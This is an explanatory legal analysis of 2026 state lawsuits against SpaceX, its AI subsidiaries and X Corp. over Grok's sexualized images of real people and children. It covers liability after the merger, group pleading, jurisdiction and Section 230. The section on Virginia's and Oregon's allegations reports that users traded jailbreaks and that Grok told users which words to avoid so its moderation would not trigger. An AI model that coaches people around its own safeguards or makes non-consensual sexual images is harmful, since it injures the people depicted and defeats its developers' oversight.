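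The brands could still matter in a consumer protection case, where a court looks at what a company led its customers to believe. A customer who signed up in August saw SpaceX's name on the product, and Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had called Grok one of the company's products. The states could argue that SpaceX had presented itself as the company behind Grok's safety promises. They could not use that argument for a customer who signed up in December 2025, when the product carried xAI's name.

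### What happens to old liabilities

A new name, a new owner, a merger and a dissolution have different effects on the claims people already have against a company:

| Event | What happens to the company | Who owes its old liabilities | Did it happen here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of name | It continues under another name | The same company | Yes, to both Grok companies in autumn 2026 (inferred) |
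| Change of owner | It continues under another owner | The same company | Yes, indirectly, to X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and X Corp. in February |
| Merger into another company | It disappears into the other company | The surviving company | Yes, to X.AI Holdings Corp., which became part of X.AI Holdings LLC |
| Dissolution | It stops trading, settles its debts and closes | The company for a limited time, and sometimes owners who received its assets | Musk announced it for xAI, but there is no good evidence that it happened |

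Dissolving the Grok companies now would not end the states' claims. A company that closes down is supposed to provide for its creditors before its owners receive anything. Nevada lets people bring claims against a dissolved corporation for a limited period, and claimants may be able to pursue the owners for assets they took out of the company.

Dissolution could even make things worse for SpaceX. Someone would have to take over Grok's models, staff and customers, and if SpaceX did, a court might hold that it had also taken on the old liabilities. Keeping the two companies under new names gives SpaceX the shared branding without that risk. It is not clear whether Musk's lawyers had this in mind, but the dissolution he announced in May would have been riskier for SpaceX than the renaming that seems to have happened.

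### Plaintiffs begin to name SpaceX

Baltimore sued on 24 March, seven weeks after the merger. Its complaint contains very little about SpaceX in particular. The city introduces SpaceX as a Texas corporation that Musk founded in 2002 and has run as chief executive ever since, and states that the purchase of xAI was announced on 2 February. The city does not identify any decision about Grok that SpaceX made.

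Baltimore's complaint has the same problem in explaining why a Maryland court has jurisdiction over each company. It has a paragraph about the two xAI companies developing Grok and offering it in Maryland, and another about X Corp. distributing it there, but none about SpaceX. For SpaceX, Baltimore relies on general statements that the "Defendants" advertised and distributed Grok in the city. It also attributes most of the misconduct to the "Defendants" as a group.

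The timing makes this harder to sustain. Baltimore's evidence is mainly about the surge, the January restrictions and the safety promises on the companies' websites as of 30 January, all from before SpaceX owned Grok. One of the pictures Musk shared on New Year's Eve shows a SpaceX rocket, but he posted it from his own account, and Baltimore describes him there as the public face of xAI and X.

SpaceX's role in the case is easier to justify for preventing future violations than for penalizing past ones. Baltimore wants both penalties and a court order against further violations, and since February SpaceX has owned the companies that would have to obey that order.

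Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued X.AI Corp. and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June, three days before SpaceX expected its shares to begin trading. His *Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI fired him for pressing it to make Grok safer. Among other things, he says he complained in December 2024, shortly after the release of Grok's image generator, that safety work had too few resources. His testimony about this could help the states show what xAI's managers knew a year before the surge, though a win in his retaliation case would not establish that anyone misled consumers.

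Kim lost his job on 15 September 2025, more than four months before the merger, so SpaceX was not then his employer's parent. He alleges that SpaceX "owns and operates xAI and has taken on its assets and liabilities". SpaceX does own xAI, but the claim about liabilities does not match the merger agreement, under which X.AI Holdings LLC took on the holding company's liabilities and X.AI Corp. kept its own. The claim is a reasonable description of SpaceX's consolidated accounts, which may explain the confusion. To hold SpaceX liable for his dismissal, Kim would need some further fact, such as SpaceX later taking over X.AI Corp.'s business.

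Kim's complaint is also evidence against reading Musk's May post literally. A month after Musk said xAI would dissolve, Kim still described X.AI Corp. as a SpaceX-owned company headquartered in Palo Alto. Kim no longer worked there, so this is only modest evidence.

Kim may be more useful to the states on the question of which Grok company employed the engineers. He names X.AI Corp. as his employer and does not sue X.AI LLC, which presented itself to the Colorado court as Grok's developer. If he is right, X.AI Corp. employed at least some of the people who built Grok, and the states were wise to sue both companies.

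SpaceX had owned Grok and X for almost ten months when Virginia and Oregon sued in November, so the two states could look for evidence of SpaceX's own conduct during that time. Baltimore had sued shortly after SpaceX acquired Grok and X.

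## November 2026: what the two states say each company did

Virginia and Oregon brought consumer protection cases, so their central accusation is that Musk's companies misled customers about how safe Grok and X were. The images are evidence that the assurances were false. In his office's announcement, Virginia Attorney General Jones says he is acting for the millions of Virginians with X accounts whom "the company's false reassurances" misled. That group includes people whose photos Grok never altered. It may not include a child who has no X account but whose photo a classmate altered in the Grok app, even though that child has a far stronger grievance.

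Because the case is about promises, the states have to show who made them. Stanciuc quotes Jones, who did not mention SpaceX, as saying that "xAI and X told consumers they were being protected from abuses."

Rankin (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that both complaints draw heavily on journalists' investigations. The states therefore probably have few of the companies' internal messages so far. This would explain why the reported allegations include many details about what Grok produced and what the companies said in public, but little about who inside the group made the decisions.

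### SpaceXSI: missing safeguards and "Spicy" mode

Most of the allegations concern how xAI built Grok. According to Silverman, Oregon says Grok lacked industry-standard protections, including adequate red-teaming before release (having testers attack a product to find its flaws), filters on requests and finished images, independent evaluations, and monitoring of the tricks people used to get around the limits. Virginia adds that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent sexualized images, which would make it harder for xAI to argue that doing so was impossible.

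The standing instructions that xAI gave Grok are the best public evidence that the weak limits were deliberate. Virginia's complaint quotes one instruction to "assume good intent" and another saying that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was under age. xAI published these instructions, so their wording should not be in dispute. Their effect is less certain. An instruction to assume good intent may only stop a chatbot from refusing innocent requests, and xAI also had a separate instruction forbidding child sexual abuse material. The states will need tests or testimony from engineers to show that the permissive instructions changed what Grok produced.

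Virginia alleges in its complaint that Grok was lagging behind its competitors and that Musk led a strategy of using sexual content to attract users. In their joint letter of January, the attorneys general had already accused xAI of marketing Grok's permissiveness as a selling point, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*.

"Spicy" mode supports the allegation about motive, but reports of the lawsuits disagree about whether it worked on real photos. Claims Journal reports that both lawsuits say it did, while Silverman, describing Oregon's complaint, mentions only AI-generated images. If it did not work on real photos, it still shows what xAI wanted to sell, but it probably did not produce most of the altered photos on X.

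Investigators in Jones's office tested Grok and found that it moderated images inconsistently and advised users to avoid the words that triggered its moderation, according to Claims Journal. This could be very damaging to SpaceXSI, whose public defence is that users worked hard to get around its safeguards. Virginia also alleges that users openly traded "jailbreaks", requests worded to get past a chatbot's limits, and that Musk's companies were slow to respond.

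Oregon cites reports to the CyberTipline as evidence that the companies knew about the danger. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child exploitation online. xAI submitted more than 135,000 reports from 2025 onward. Fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. Reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026.

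These figures are good evidence that the companies knew people were using their services to exploit children, but weaker evidence that Grok caused the increase. X Corp. also reports material unrelated to Grok, and a company that improves its detection will submit more reports even if the amount of abuse stays the same. xAI could cite the reports as proof that it took the problem seriously, although reports do not protect anyone if investigators cannot use them.

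The states must also show that one of the Grok companies made a misleading statement. Oregon cites xAI's policies prohibiting the sexual exploitation of children. SpaceXSI can reply that these were rules for users, not promises about what Grok would refuse to do. Oregon answers that an ordinary customer who reads such a rule expects the company to have built something to enforce it.

### X Corp.: public replies, "zero tolerance" and slow removal

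Oregon argues that X Corp.'s network was so large that @grok's altered pictures could quickly reach many people.

The states also accuse X Corp. of leaving images up. Both complaints cite sexualized images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found were still accessible a week or more later. The Record adds that many images remained accessible at separate web addresses after their removal, so X Corp. may have taken down a post while anyone with a direct link could still open the picture.

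These failures matter to a consumer case because X had said in its rules that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Leaving images of children up for a week is hard to reconcile with that statement, even if, as X Corp. can reasonably argue, the phrase describes how it treats offenders and does not guarantee that no such material will ever appear.

On 14 January, X said it had stopped @grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. That statement is more specific, so it is easier to test. Virginia calls X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because people could still make such images in Grok's own app and on its website.

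X Corp. has a decent answer to that part of the allegation. The statement was about @grok on X, so the separate app's capabilities do not make it literally false. Virginia would have to argue that the statement led users to believe the whole problem had been fixed. When Maryland announced the January letter, it acknowledged that xAI's recent measures appeared to have reduced the volume of images, which is slightly awkward for the states. Tests showing that @grok itself still made the forbidden edits would be much better evidence against X Corp., and Oregon cites later tests in which Grok could still produce sexualized images in some circumstances.

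### SpaceX: an owner with few reported acts of its own

The states begin their accounts of SpaceX with what it owns. The Oregon Department of Justice describes X and Grok as SpaceX products. If the states mean that SpaceX developed Grok, the merger agreement is good evidence against that claim, because it shows that SpaceX bought Grok's developer more than two years after Grok's release.

According to The Record, both suits allege that executives at a SpaceX subsidiary decided to allow sexual deepfakes in order to increase Grok's market share. If the complaints say that, SpaceX did not make the most important decision in the case, unless the states can show that someone was acting for SpaceX when making it.

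The Record also reports Virginia's claim that "SpaceX and its subsidiaries" promoted Grok's "rebellious streak". Virginia quotes a promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions" other AI systems rejected. Both that promise and the phrase "rebellious streak" come from xAI's launch announcement in November 2023, when SpaceX did not own xAI. Virginia would need an example of SpaceX promoting Grok in its own name, and it is more likely to find one from after July 2026, when the AI business took the SpaceXAI brand.

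The profit allegation has a similar problem with dates. Virginia says that limiting image generation to paying subscribers in January did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". The restriction began more than three weeks before SpaceX's purchase took effect. Any profit SpaceX received afterwards came to it as the owner, in the way any parent company hopes to profit from a subsidiary.

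Oregon takes its user numbers for Grok and X from SpaceX's own securities filings. These numbers are evidence only of how far the images could spread, not of any promise about safety. The filings also help Oregon a little because SpaceX treats Grok and X in them as integrated platforms with a shared audience.

A state that wants to hold SpaceX responsible for more than its own statements would normally plead one of three theories:

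- **Control:** SpaceX itself directed the conduct, or knew about it and had the power to stop it.
- **Agency:** the subsidiaries acted on SpaceX's behalf and under its direction, so that the law treats their acts as SpaceX's.
- **Common enterprise:** the companies mixed their staff, money and marketing so thoroughly that they were in effect one business, and each is responsible for the deception.

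The announcements and news reports do not attribute any of these theories by name to either state. Rayfield comes closest to the control theory when he says that SpaceX "allowed" the content and "knowingly designed" an unsafe product. The complaints may still include these theories, because a lawyer can plead agency in one sentence that journalists would have little reason to quote.

The states have a better case against SpaceX for the period since February. Claims Journal notes that a Reuters report published that month found Grok making sexualized images of people even after users warned it that the subjects had not consented. Such tests count against SpaceX only if they took place after 2 February, and the states must still show what SpaceX did or failed to do about the results.

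### When a complaint says "Defendants"

Lawyers call it group pleading when a complaint accuses "Defendants" of something without specifying which one did it. Rankin quotes an example from Virginia's complaint. Virginia first alleges that a single company, "it", removed safeguards to promote "its lagging product, Grok", then extends the accusation to all four companies: "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature."

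The complaint also attributes Grok's standing instructions to the defendants collectively, calling them "Defendants' published system prompt materials", although xAI published them. It also says that "Defendants declined to implement" the safeguards other developers used. In 2025 SpaceX was at most a small investor in xAI and had no decision to make about Grok's safeguards.

Reporters mostly paraphrase Oregon's complaint, so it is harder to tell how far the complaint does this. Private plaintiffs also combine companies. Jane Doe's *Class Action Complaint* refers to the two Grok companies as a single "xAI" or "Defendant".

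One objection to group pleading is that it is unfair to individual defendants. If a complaint says that "Defendants told users that safeguards were in place", X Corp. can defend the statement as true, but SpaceX does not know whether it is accused of making it. Group pleading also lets evidence against one company count against the others, which gives the state the benefit of piercing the corporate veil without having to justify it. Virginia's court rules require a complaint to inform each opponent clearly of the true nature of the claim, and Oregon's require it to state the facts behind the claim. Judges tend to be stricter when a complaint alleges deception.

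The states' best answer is that Musk's companies have made themselves hard to tell apart. When the companies responded to the lawsuits, Silverman attributed the statement to a SpaceXSI spokesperson, while Claims Journal attributed the same words to X's safety team, which posted them on X. A state can fairly ask how an outsider would know which company was speaking. Most of the evidence on who did what is also in the companies' own files.

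That answer should work reasonably well for SpaceXSI and X Corp., which both helped put Grok's images in front of the public. It works much less well for SpaceX and the events of December and January, because the date of SpaceX's purchase is public. A judge who found the complaint too vague would usually allow it to be rewritten with more detail. SpaceX would gain time and a clearer accusation, but would not necessarily be dismissed from the case.

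### Virginia's test: is the company a "supplier"?

The Virginia Consumer Protection Act applies to fraudulent acts that a "supplier" commits in connection with a "consumer transaction". Under section 59.1-198 of the Virginia Code, suppliers include sellers, lessors, licensors and professionals that advertise, solicit or engage in consumer transactions, as well as manufacturers and distributors that sell goods or services for others to resell to consumers. A consumer transaction includes advertising, selling or licensing something for personal, family or household use.

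Virginia must also prove an act that the law prohibits. HackerNoon's *Virginia Attorney General Targets Meta for Consumer Protection Violations* reproduces part of the state's earlier complaint against Meta. In that complaint, Virginia relied on the law's bans on misrepresenting a product's characteristics, benefits, standard or quality, and on using any other deception or false promise. The same bans fit its accusation that Musk's companies misrepresented "that they implemented and enforced safeguards".

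Most people use X without paying, so the companies may argue that there was no consumer transaction. The Act's wording helps Virginia because it covers advertising and licensing as well as sales, and anyone who opens an X account accepts a licence to use the service. The Meta case, which includes claims under the same Act over free social networks, is also encouraging for the state. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *ICYMI Ahead of Meta Trial Attorney General Jones Secures Critical Win* reports that a federal judge refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial. However, the ruling does not bind the Richmond court, and it is not clear whether the judge considered the definition of a supplier.

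### Oregon's test: what did the company say or do?

Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act has no "supplier" requirement. It applies to any "person", including any corporation, that uses a prohibited practice in the course of its business. SpaceX is plainly a person in this sense, so in Portland the argument will be about its conduct. Silverman reports three kinds of claim:

- **Misrepresentation:** the company said that its goods or services had characteristics or qualities they lacked. Oregon's law allows conduct, or a failure to disclose a fact, to count as a representation.
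- **Non-disclosure:** the company delivered a product without revealing a serious defect that it knew about.
- **Unconscionable tactics:** the company used grossly unfair methods in connection with selling or supplying something.

For its non-disclosure claim, Oregon must prove that the companies knew about the defect. The publicity around the images in early January is good evidence that they did, but customers also learned of the defect from it. The claim is therefore strongest for people who signed up before the surge, if Oregon can show from reports or internal complaints that xAI already knew.

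The claim about unconscionable tactics is the most novel. The law's examples include taking advantage of a customer's ignorance or infirmity, and knowingly letting a customer make a deal with no real benefit. Neither is much like releasing an image generator with weak safeguards. The list is not exhaustive, so Oregon can ask the court to extend it. But the examples are about mistreating customers, and many of the people in Grok's pictures were not customers. Oregon will probably do better to focus on X users who posted ordinary photos without knowing that a stranger could use @grok to undress them.

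The two laws fit the four companies unevenly:

| Company | Virginia: a "supplier" of Grok or X? | Oregon: a misleading statement or omission of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. | Yes, if it sold or licensed Grok to consumers | Arguably, if it issued xAI's policies or delivered Grok knowing of the defect |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Yes, on the same condition | Arguably, on the same condition |
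| X Corp. | Yes, because it offers X to the public and sells subscriptions | Yes, on the states' account: "zero tolerance" and the January statement |
| SpaceX | Doubtful, especially before July 2026 | None reported about Grok's safety |

The condition for the two Grok companies could be a problem in Virginia, because a company that only developed the model and left an affiliate to deal with the public might not be a supplier. But Virginia can be fairly confident that at least one of the two sold SuperGrok.

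SpaceX is almost certainly a supplier, because it sells Starlink internet service to households. But the deception must be connected with the transaction, and nobody alleges that SpaceX misled its Starlink customers. So Virginia would have to show that SpaceX itself advertised, licensed or sold Grok or X. The SpaceXAI brand would not be enough by itself, because a subsidiary can use its parent's name without making the parent the seller.

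### SpaceXSI's reply

In its statement, SpaceXSI calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated. The company blames users who worked "aggressively" to circumvent its safeguards and says it promptly tightened those safeguards. It says classifiers screen every request and check every finished image. It also says it takes action against accounts, notifies law enforcement and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

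A user's misconduct is not in itself a defence to the charge of misleading customers. Proof that the safeguards existed at the time and took real effort to defeat would help SpaceXSI, but AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough. The statement describes the classifiers in the present tense, so it does not address Oregon's allegation that Grok lacked adequate filters during the surge.

The statement is also narrower than the accusation, since it says Grok's protections are designed to refuse "explicit" images of minors or real people. Many of the pictures from December and January showed women in bikinis or underwear, which the states call sexualized but SpaceXSI may not regard as explicit. The company's description of its protections could therefore be true even if Grok continued to make some of the images the states object to.

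Musk's companies have taken the same position in court. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. By November the group was suing at least two people in the United States over similar allegations. Winning those cases would show that the users broke the law or their contracts, but it would not settle whether xAI had misled everyone else about its safeguards.

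SpaceXSI is using a different defence in Britain, where the lawmaker Jess Asato is suing over sexualized images that Grok users made of her. The company argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach a person's right to privacy, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). That argument would be of little help against Virginia and Oregon, which are suing over what the companies told consumers.

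SpaceXSI's statement does not directly address the lawsuits or dispute that any of the four companies is a proper defendant, and no such objection had been reported in the news by early December. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The lack of a reported objection is weak evidence that the companies accept being defendants, because they have 21 days from service of a complaint to respond in Virginia and 30 days in Oregon. Even if the states served the companies on the day they sued, the first response was not due until 14 December.

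## The first defences: where each company can be sued, and who can claim immunity for user content

Before anyone gathers evidence about Grok, each company can ask the judge to dismiss the claims against it. Two defences usually come up at this stage. A company can argue that the court lacks personal jurisdiction, or power over the company, because it has too little to do with the state. It can also claim immunity under Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. Both defences depend on what each company did, so a judge could dismiss one defendant and keep the others. SpaceX has the best argument on jurisdiction, and X Corp. has the best claim to immunity.

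### None of the four companies is at home in Virginia or Oregon

A court with general jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a state's courts have this power only over companies that are "at home" there. A company is ordinarily at home in the states where it is incorporated and has its headquarters.

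The plaintiffs in that case, residents of Argentina, sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that Daimler's Argentine subsidiary had helped Argentina's military dictatorship kidnap and kill workers. A US subsidiary sold many of Daimler's cars in California, but the Supreme Court held that these sales did not make Daimler at home there.

In *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), the City of Baltimore and Jane Doe give the home states of the companies they sued. X Corp. moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Bastrop, Texas, in September 2024, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024).

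| Company | Home state on paper | Headquarters | Its own dealings with Virginians and Oregonians over Grok or X |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. | Nevada | Palo Alto, California (early 2026) | Develops Grok and may sell subscriptions |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Nevada | Probably the same | Develops Grok and may sell subscriptions |
| X Corp. | Nevada | Bastrop, Texas | Provides X accounts and sells subscriptions |
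| SpaceX | Texas | Starbase, Texas | None reported |

The rule about home states has one exception, but it is unlikely to help the plaintiffs. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania make companies accept general jurisdiction as a condition of registering to do business there. Virginia's registration law has no such condition, and the Oregon Supreme Court held in *Figueroa v. BNSF Railway* (2017) that a company does not accept general jurisdiction by registering there.

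### X Corp. and SpaceXSI will struggle to avoid these courts

The states therefore need specific jurisdiction, which requires that the company deliberately did business in the state and that the claims "arise out of or relate to" that business.

The leading case is *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). A woman died in Montana when the tread came off a tire on her Ford Explorer. Ford argued that it could not be sued there over the crash because it had designed, built and first sold that car elsewhere. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Ford had spent years advertising, selling and servicing the same model in Montana, and this business was closely enough connected to the crash.

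X Corp.'s connection is closer than Ford's because each X user the Virginia Attorney General's Office is acting for has a contract with X Corp., and the claim is about what the company told those users.

State courts have already rejected similar objections from other social networks. The Vermont Supreme Court held in 2025 that Vermont could sue Meta over Instagram's effects on young users. In 2024 the Indiana Court of Appeals revived the state's consumer suits against TikTok after a trial judge had dismissed them partly for lack of jurisdiction. The court also held that people who exchange their data for free videos can be parties to a consumer transaction, which would help Virginia with a different part of its case.

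SpaceXSI can control where Grok's features are available, which would weaken any argument that it offers Grok everywhere and has never singled out Virginia or Oregon. In January xAI said it had blocked some images in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", as Stempel reported for Reuters when Baltimore sued. Minnesota then passed a law against AI tools that produce nude images of real people, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI told a federal court it would suspend features for Minnesota users, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in the state by the time the judge refused to put the law on hold on 4 September.

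An appeals court temporarily blocked the Minnesota law on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The episode is still useful to Virginia and Oregon, because a company that can withdraw a feature from one state has evidently chosen to offer it in the others. Baltimore makes a related argument in its complaint, alleging that the companies know their users' locations from internet addresses and other location tools.

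One of the two SpaceXSI companies might still be able to show that it can't be sued in Virginia or Oregon. If the LLC sold every subscription and wrote every public statement, the corporation could argue that it only did engineering work in California. The states could reply that it built a product for sale across the country, and they would want to see the contracts between the two companies before a judge decided.

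### SpaceX does not acquire its subsidiaries' contacts

The dealings of X Corp. and SpaceXSI with Virginians are not automatically treated as SpaceX's own, because each company is a separate legal person for jurisdiction as well as for debts. In *Daimler*, the lower court had attributed the US subsidiary's California business to its German parent, Daimler, reasoning that the work was so important that Daimler would otherwise have done it itself. The Supreme Court rejected that test because almost anything a subsidiary does is something its parent would otherwise want done, so the test would nearly always favour jurisdiction.

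A state can get around this in two main ways. It can show that the parent ignored the separation between the companies so thoroughly that the court should treat them as one, or that the parent used the subsidiary to act in the state. Virginia's statute on out-of-state defendants covers a company that acts "directly or by an agent", wording that also appears in the Maryland law Baltimore relies on. Oregon's rule extends as far as the Constitution allows. In both states, the attorney general would need evidence that SpaceX directed how its AI business offered or advertised Grok, not just that it owned the business.

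SpaceX deliberately sells its own Starlink service in Virginia and Oregon, but those sales may not be related closely enough to Grok. Ford had sold the same model of car in Montana. If it had sold only tractors there, the family of someone who died in an Explorer would have had a much harder argument. Similarly, an Oregon farmer who buys a Starlink dish has not dealt with SpaceX over Grok. SpaceX's launch contracts with the Pentagon, which is in Virginia, are even less relevant.

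The connection would be stronger if SpaceX had advertised Grok to Starlink customers or sold the two services together, and stronger still if SpaceX had a contract with Grok's users. Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026), a post on a Virginia political blog, reports that users had violated "SpaceX's terms of service". Taken literally, that would mean SpaceX has a contract with every Grok user in Virginia. But "SpaceX" is probably shorthand for SpaceXSI, because the post is describing a statement that Silverman attributes to a SpaceXSI spokesperson.

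SpaceX's position is strongest on the images from December and January, when it had no dealings with Virginians or Oregonians over Grok or X. A judge could find jurisdiction over SpaceX for claims about the period since February but not for earlier claims.

Virginia's case against TikTok is the closest comparison because it includes a parent company and is in the same Richmond court. In October 2025 Judge Richard B. Campbell let the state's consumer protection claims against TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, go ahead, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The ruling is encouraging for Virginia, but it addressed whether the claims were legally sufficient and does not establish that a Virginia court has power over a parent wherever its subsidiary has customers. The Vermont ruling on Meta also offers little help against SpaceX, because Meta operates a social network itself.

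Objecting to jurisdiction also carries a risk for SpaceX. If it objects, the states could ask for documents and testimony on jurisdiction, including evidence of who made decisions about Grok, which they also want for the rest of the case. SpaceX has to decide early, because a company that answers the claims without objecting to jurisdiction usually loses the right to object.

If SpaceX won on jurisdiction, the court would dismiss it from the case without ruling on whether it had done anything wrong. The states could sue again in Texas, where SpaceX is at home, but a Texas court might refuse to impose another state's civil penalties.

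### Moving the cases to federal court, and then to Texas

Musk's companies have repeatedly tried to move private lawsuits to Texas, with mixed results. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* says Ashley St. Clair filed hers in a New York state court. Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026) shows that the case had a federal number the same day, almost certainly because xAI moved it to federal court. xAI also sued her in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying".

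Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported in July that a New York federal judge had refused to delay the transfer of St. Clair's case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene.

On 28 September a California federal judge refused to pause Doe's class action or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In August another Grok user kept a privacy case in California because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not make the terms conspicuous enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. X Corp. has successfully enforced its terms against a business, winning the transfer to Texas of an antitrust suit by the AI company Eliza Labs, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025).

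These rulings are about which court should hear a private dispute, not whether Grok's makers are immune under Section 230. They are also a poor guide to the states' cases, because Virginia and Oregon are enforcing their own laws, not suing under X's or Grok's terms. The Supreme Court similarly held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an arbitration agreement between a worker and his employer did not bind a federal agency.

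A state court also cannot transfer a case to a court in another state. To get to Texas this way, the companies would first have to remove the cases to federal court, and the usual grounds for removal do not fit:

- **Citizens of different states:** Federal courts can hear many disputes between citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen of any state. St. Clair had no such protection as an individual.
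- **Federal law:** A case can be removed if the plaintiff's own claim arises under federal law. Virginia and Oregon are using state consumer laws, and a federal defence such as Section 230 does not count.
- **Class actions:** Doe chose federal court under a law that covers large class actions. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a suit with a state as the only plaintiff is not a "mass action" under that law.

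The companies could still try to move the cases to federal court by arguing that individual consumers are the real plaintiffs, or that the state claims depend on a disputed question of federal law. They have 30 days from service of the complaint to remove a case, so the earliest possible deadline is 23 December, if the states served them on the day of filing. A federal judge who found no proper ground for removal would send the case back to state court.

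### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The service loses that protection for information it helped to make, because the law defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing information. Section 230 applies to state consumer protection claims and has no exception for attorneys general.

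Suppose a man makes a sexual image of a colleague with an unrelated program and posts it on X. X Corp. is only the host, so Section 230 will normally defeat her claim if she sues it for publishing the image or being slow to remove it. If X Corp. had made the image for him, it could not say that someone else provided all of it.

### X Corp.: immune for hosting, but perhaps not for its promises

X Corp. can argue that much of the states' case is about moderation, because they complain that images of children stayed up for a week or more, and deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. A federal judge accepted a similar argument when X challenged a California law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. But MediaPost's *Judge Narrows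 Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge threw out X's claim that Section 230 overrides a Minnesota law on election deepfakes. The rulings may differ because Minnesota's law punishes people who knowingly share the material, while California's required platforms to take it down.

The states have tried to avoid this problem by suing over what the companies promised. If X Corp. lied about its safeguards, the lie was its own speech, even though the harmful picture came from someone else.

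Good authority supports this approach, including a case from Oregon. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), an Oregon woman's former boyfriend had posted nude photos of her, and she said a Yahoo executive promised to have them taken down. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had been careless in handling their removal, but not a claim based on the promise.

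The same court later distinguished specific promises from general ones. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), it allowed misrepresentation claims against a messaging app that had promised to reveal and ban users who harassed others. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), it held that a dating app's general statement about providing a safe environment was not specific enough to avoid Section 230.

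X's "zero tolerance" rule is closer to Grindr's statement, but X's announcement on 14 January that it had stopped @grok from editing real people into revealing clothes is closer to Yolo's promise, because it describes a specific safeguard that either worked or did not. Virginia and Oregon would benefit from making that announcement central to their case against X Corp.

Their claims could be dismissed under Section 230, as claims against Google were in September 2026. A California federal judge held that Section 230 barred a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe when it contained scam apps, but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite their claims, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. X Corp. can likewise argue that, because every platform has rules, treating a broken rule as a false promise would let anyone get around Section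 230 by quoting the rules.

States have generally had better results against social networks. In the Virginia TikTok case, Judge Campbell held that Section 230 did not bar claims under the same consumer protection act that Jones is using now. A California judge tentatively reached the same conclusion about that state's TikTok suit in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). The multistate case against Meta, including claims that Meta failed to warn families about known risks, also survived an attempt to dismiss it in 2025, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office. None of these rulings binds the judges in the Grok cases, but the Richmond ruling on TikTok is probably the one X Corp. most needs to argue against.

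### SpaceXSI: whether the user or the model made the picture

SpaceXSI has a weaker claim to immunity because its model, Grok, generates the altered image, even when a user supplies the original photo and a short instruction. Baltimore alleges that Grok works from "only limited prompts" and "functions as the creator of these images".

SpaceXSI's best answer is that Grok is a tool and the user decides how to use it. If someone uploads a classmate's photo and asks Grok to undress her, the user supplies the idea that makes the result unlawful. In its lawsuit against Minnesota, xAI pointed to its terms, which forbid users to nudify people, according to Fortune (2026). Its lawsuits against users also rest on the view that the user is responsible.

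This argument has some support in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The Ninth Circuit held that a website loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it merely offers neutral tools. Roommates.com required users to state preferences, such as the sex of a roommate, which made it partly responsible for their answers.

That test could give different results for different Grok images. When a journalist got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity, Grok added the part that people object to. When a user asks for a bikini and Grok produces one, SpaceXSI can argue that Grok only followed instructions. But an image generator does much more than a blank text box, because it invents the parts of a body that the original photo does not show. The states can argue that this realism makes the picture harmful. Section 230 does not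 protect a company for content it helped to create, even if the user is also responsible.

xAI's own court papers may be awkward on this point. It complained that Minnesota was punishing AI platforms for "assisting in the creation" of protected speech, according to MPR News (2026). That was a description of the Minnesota law, not a confession, but the states could quote it beside the words "in whole or in part".

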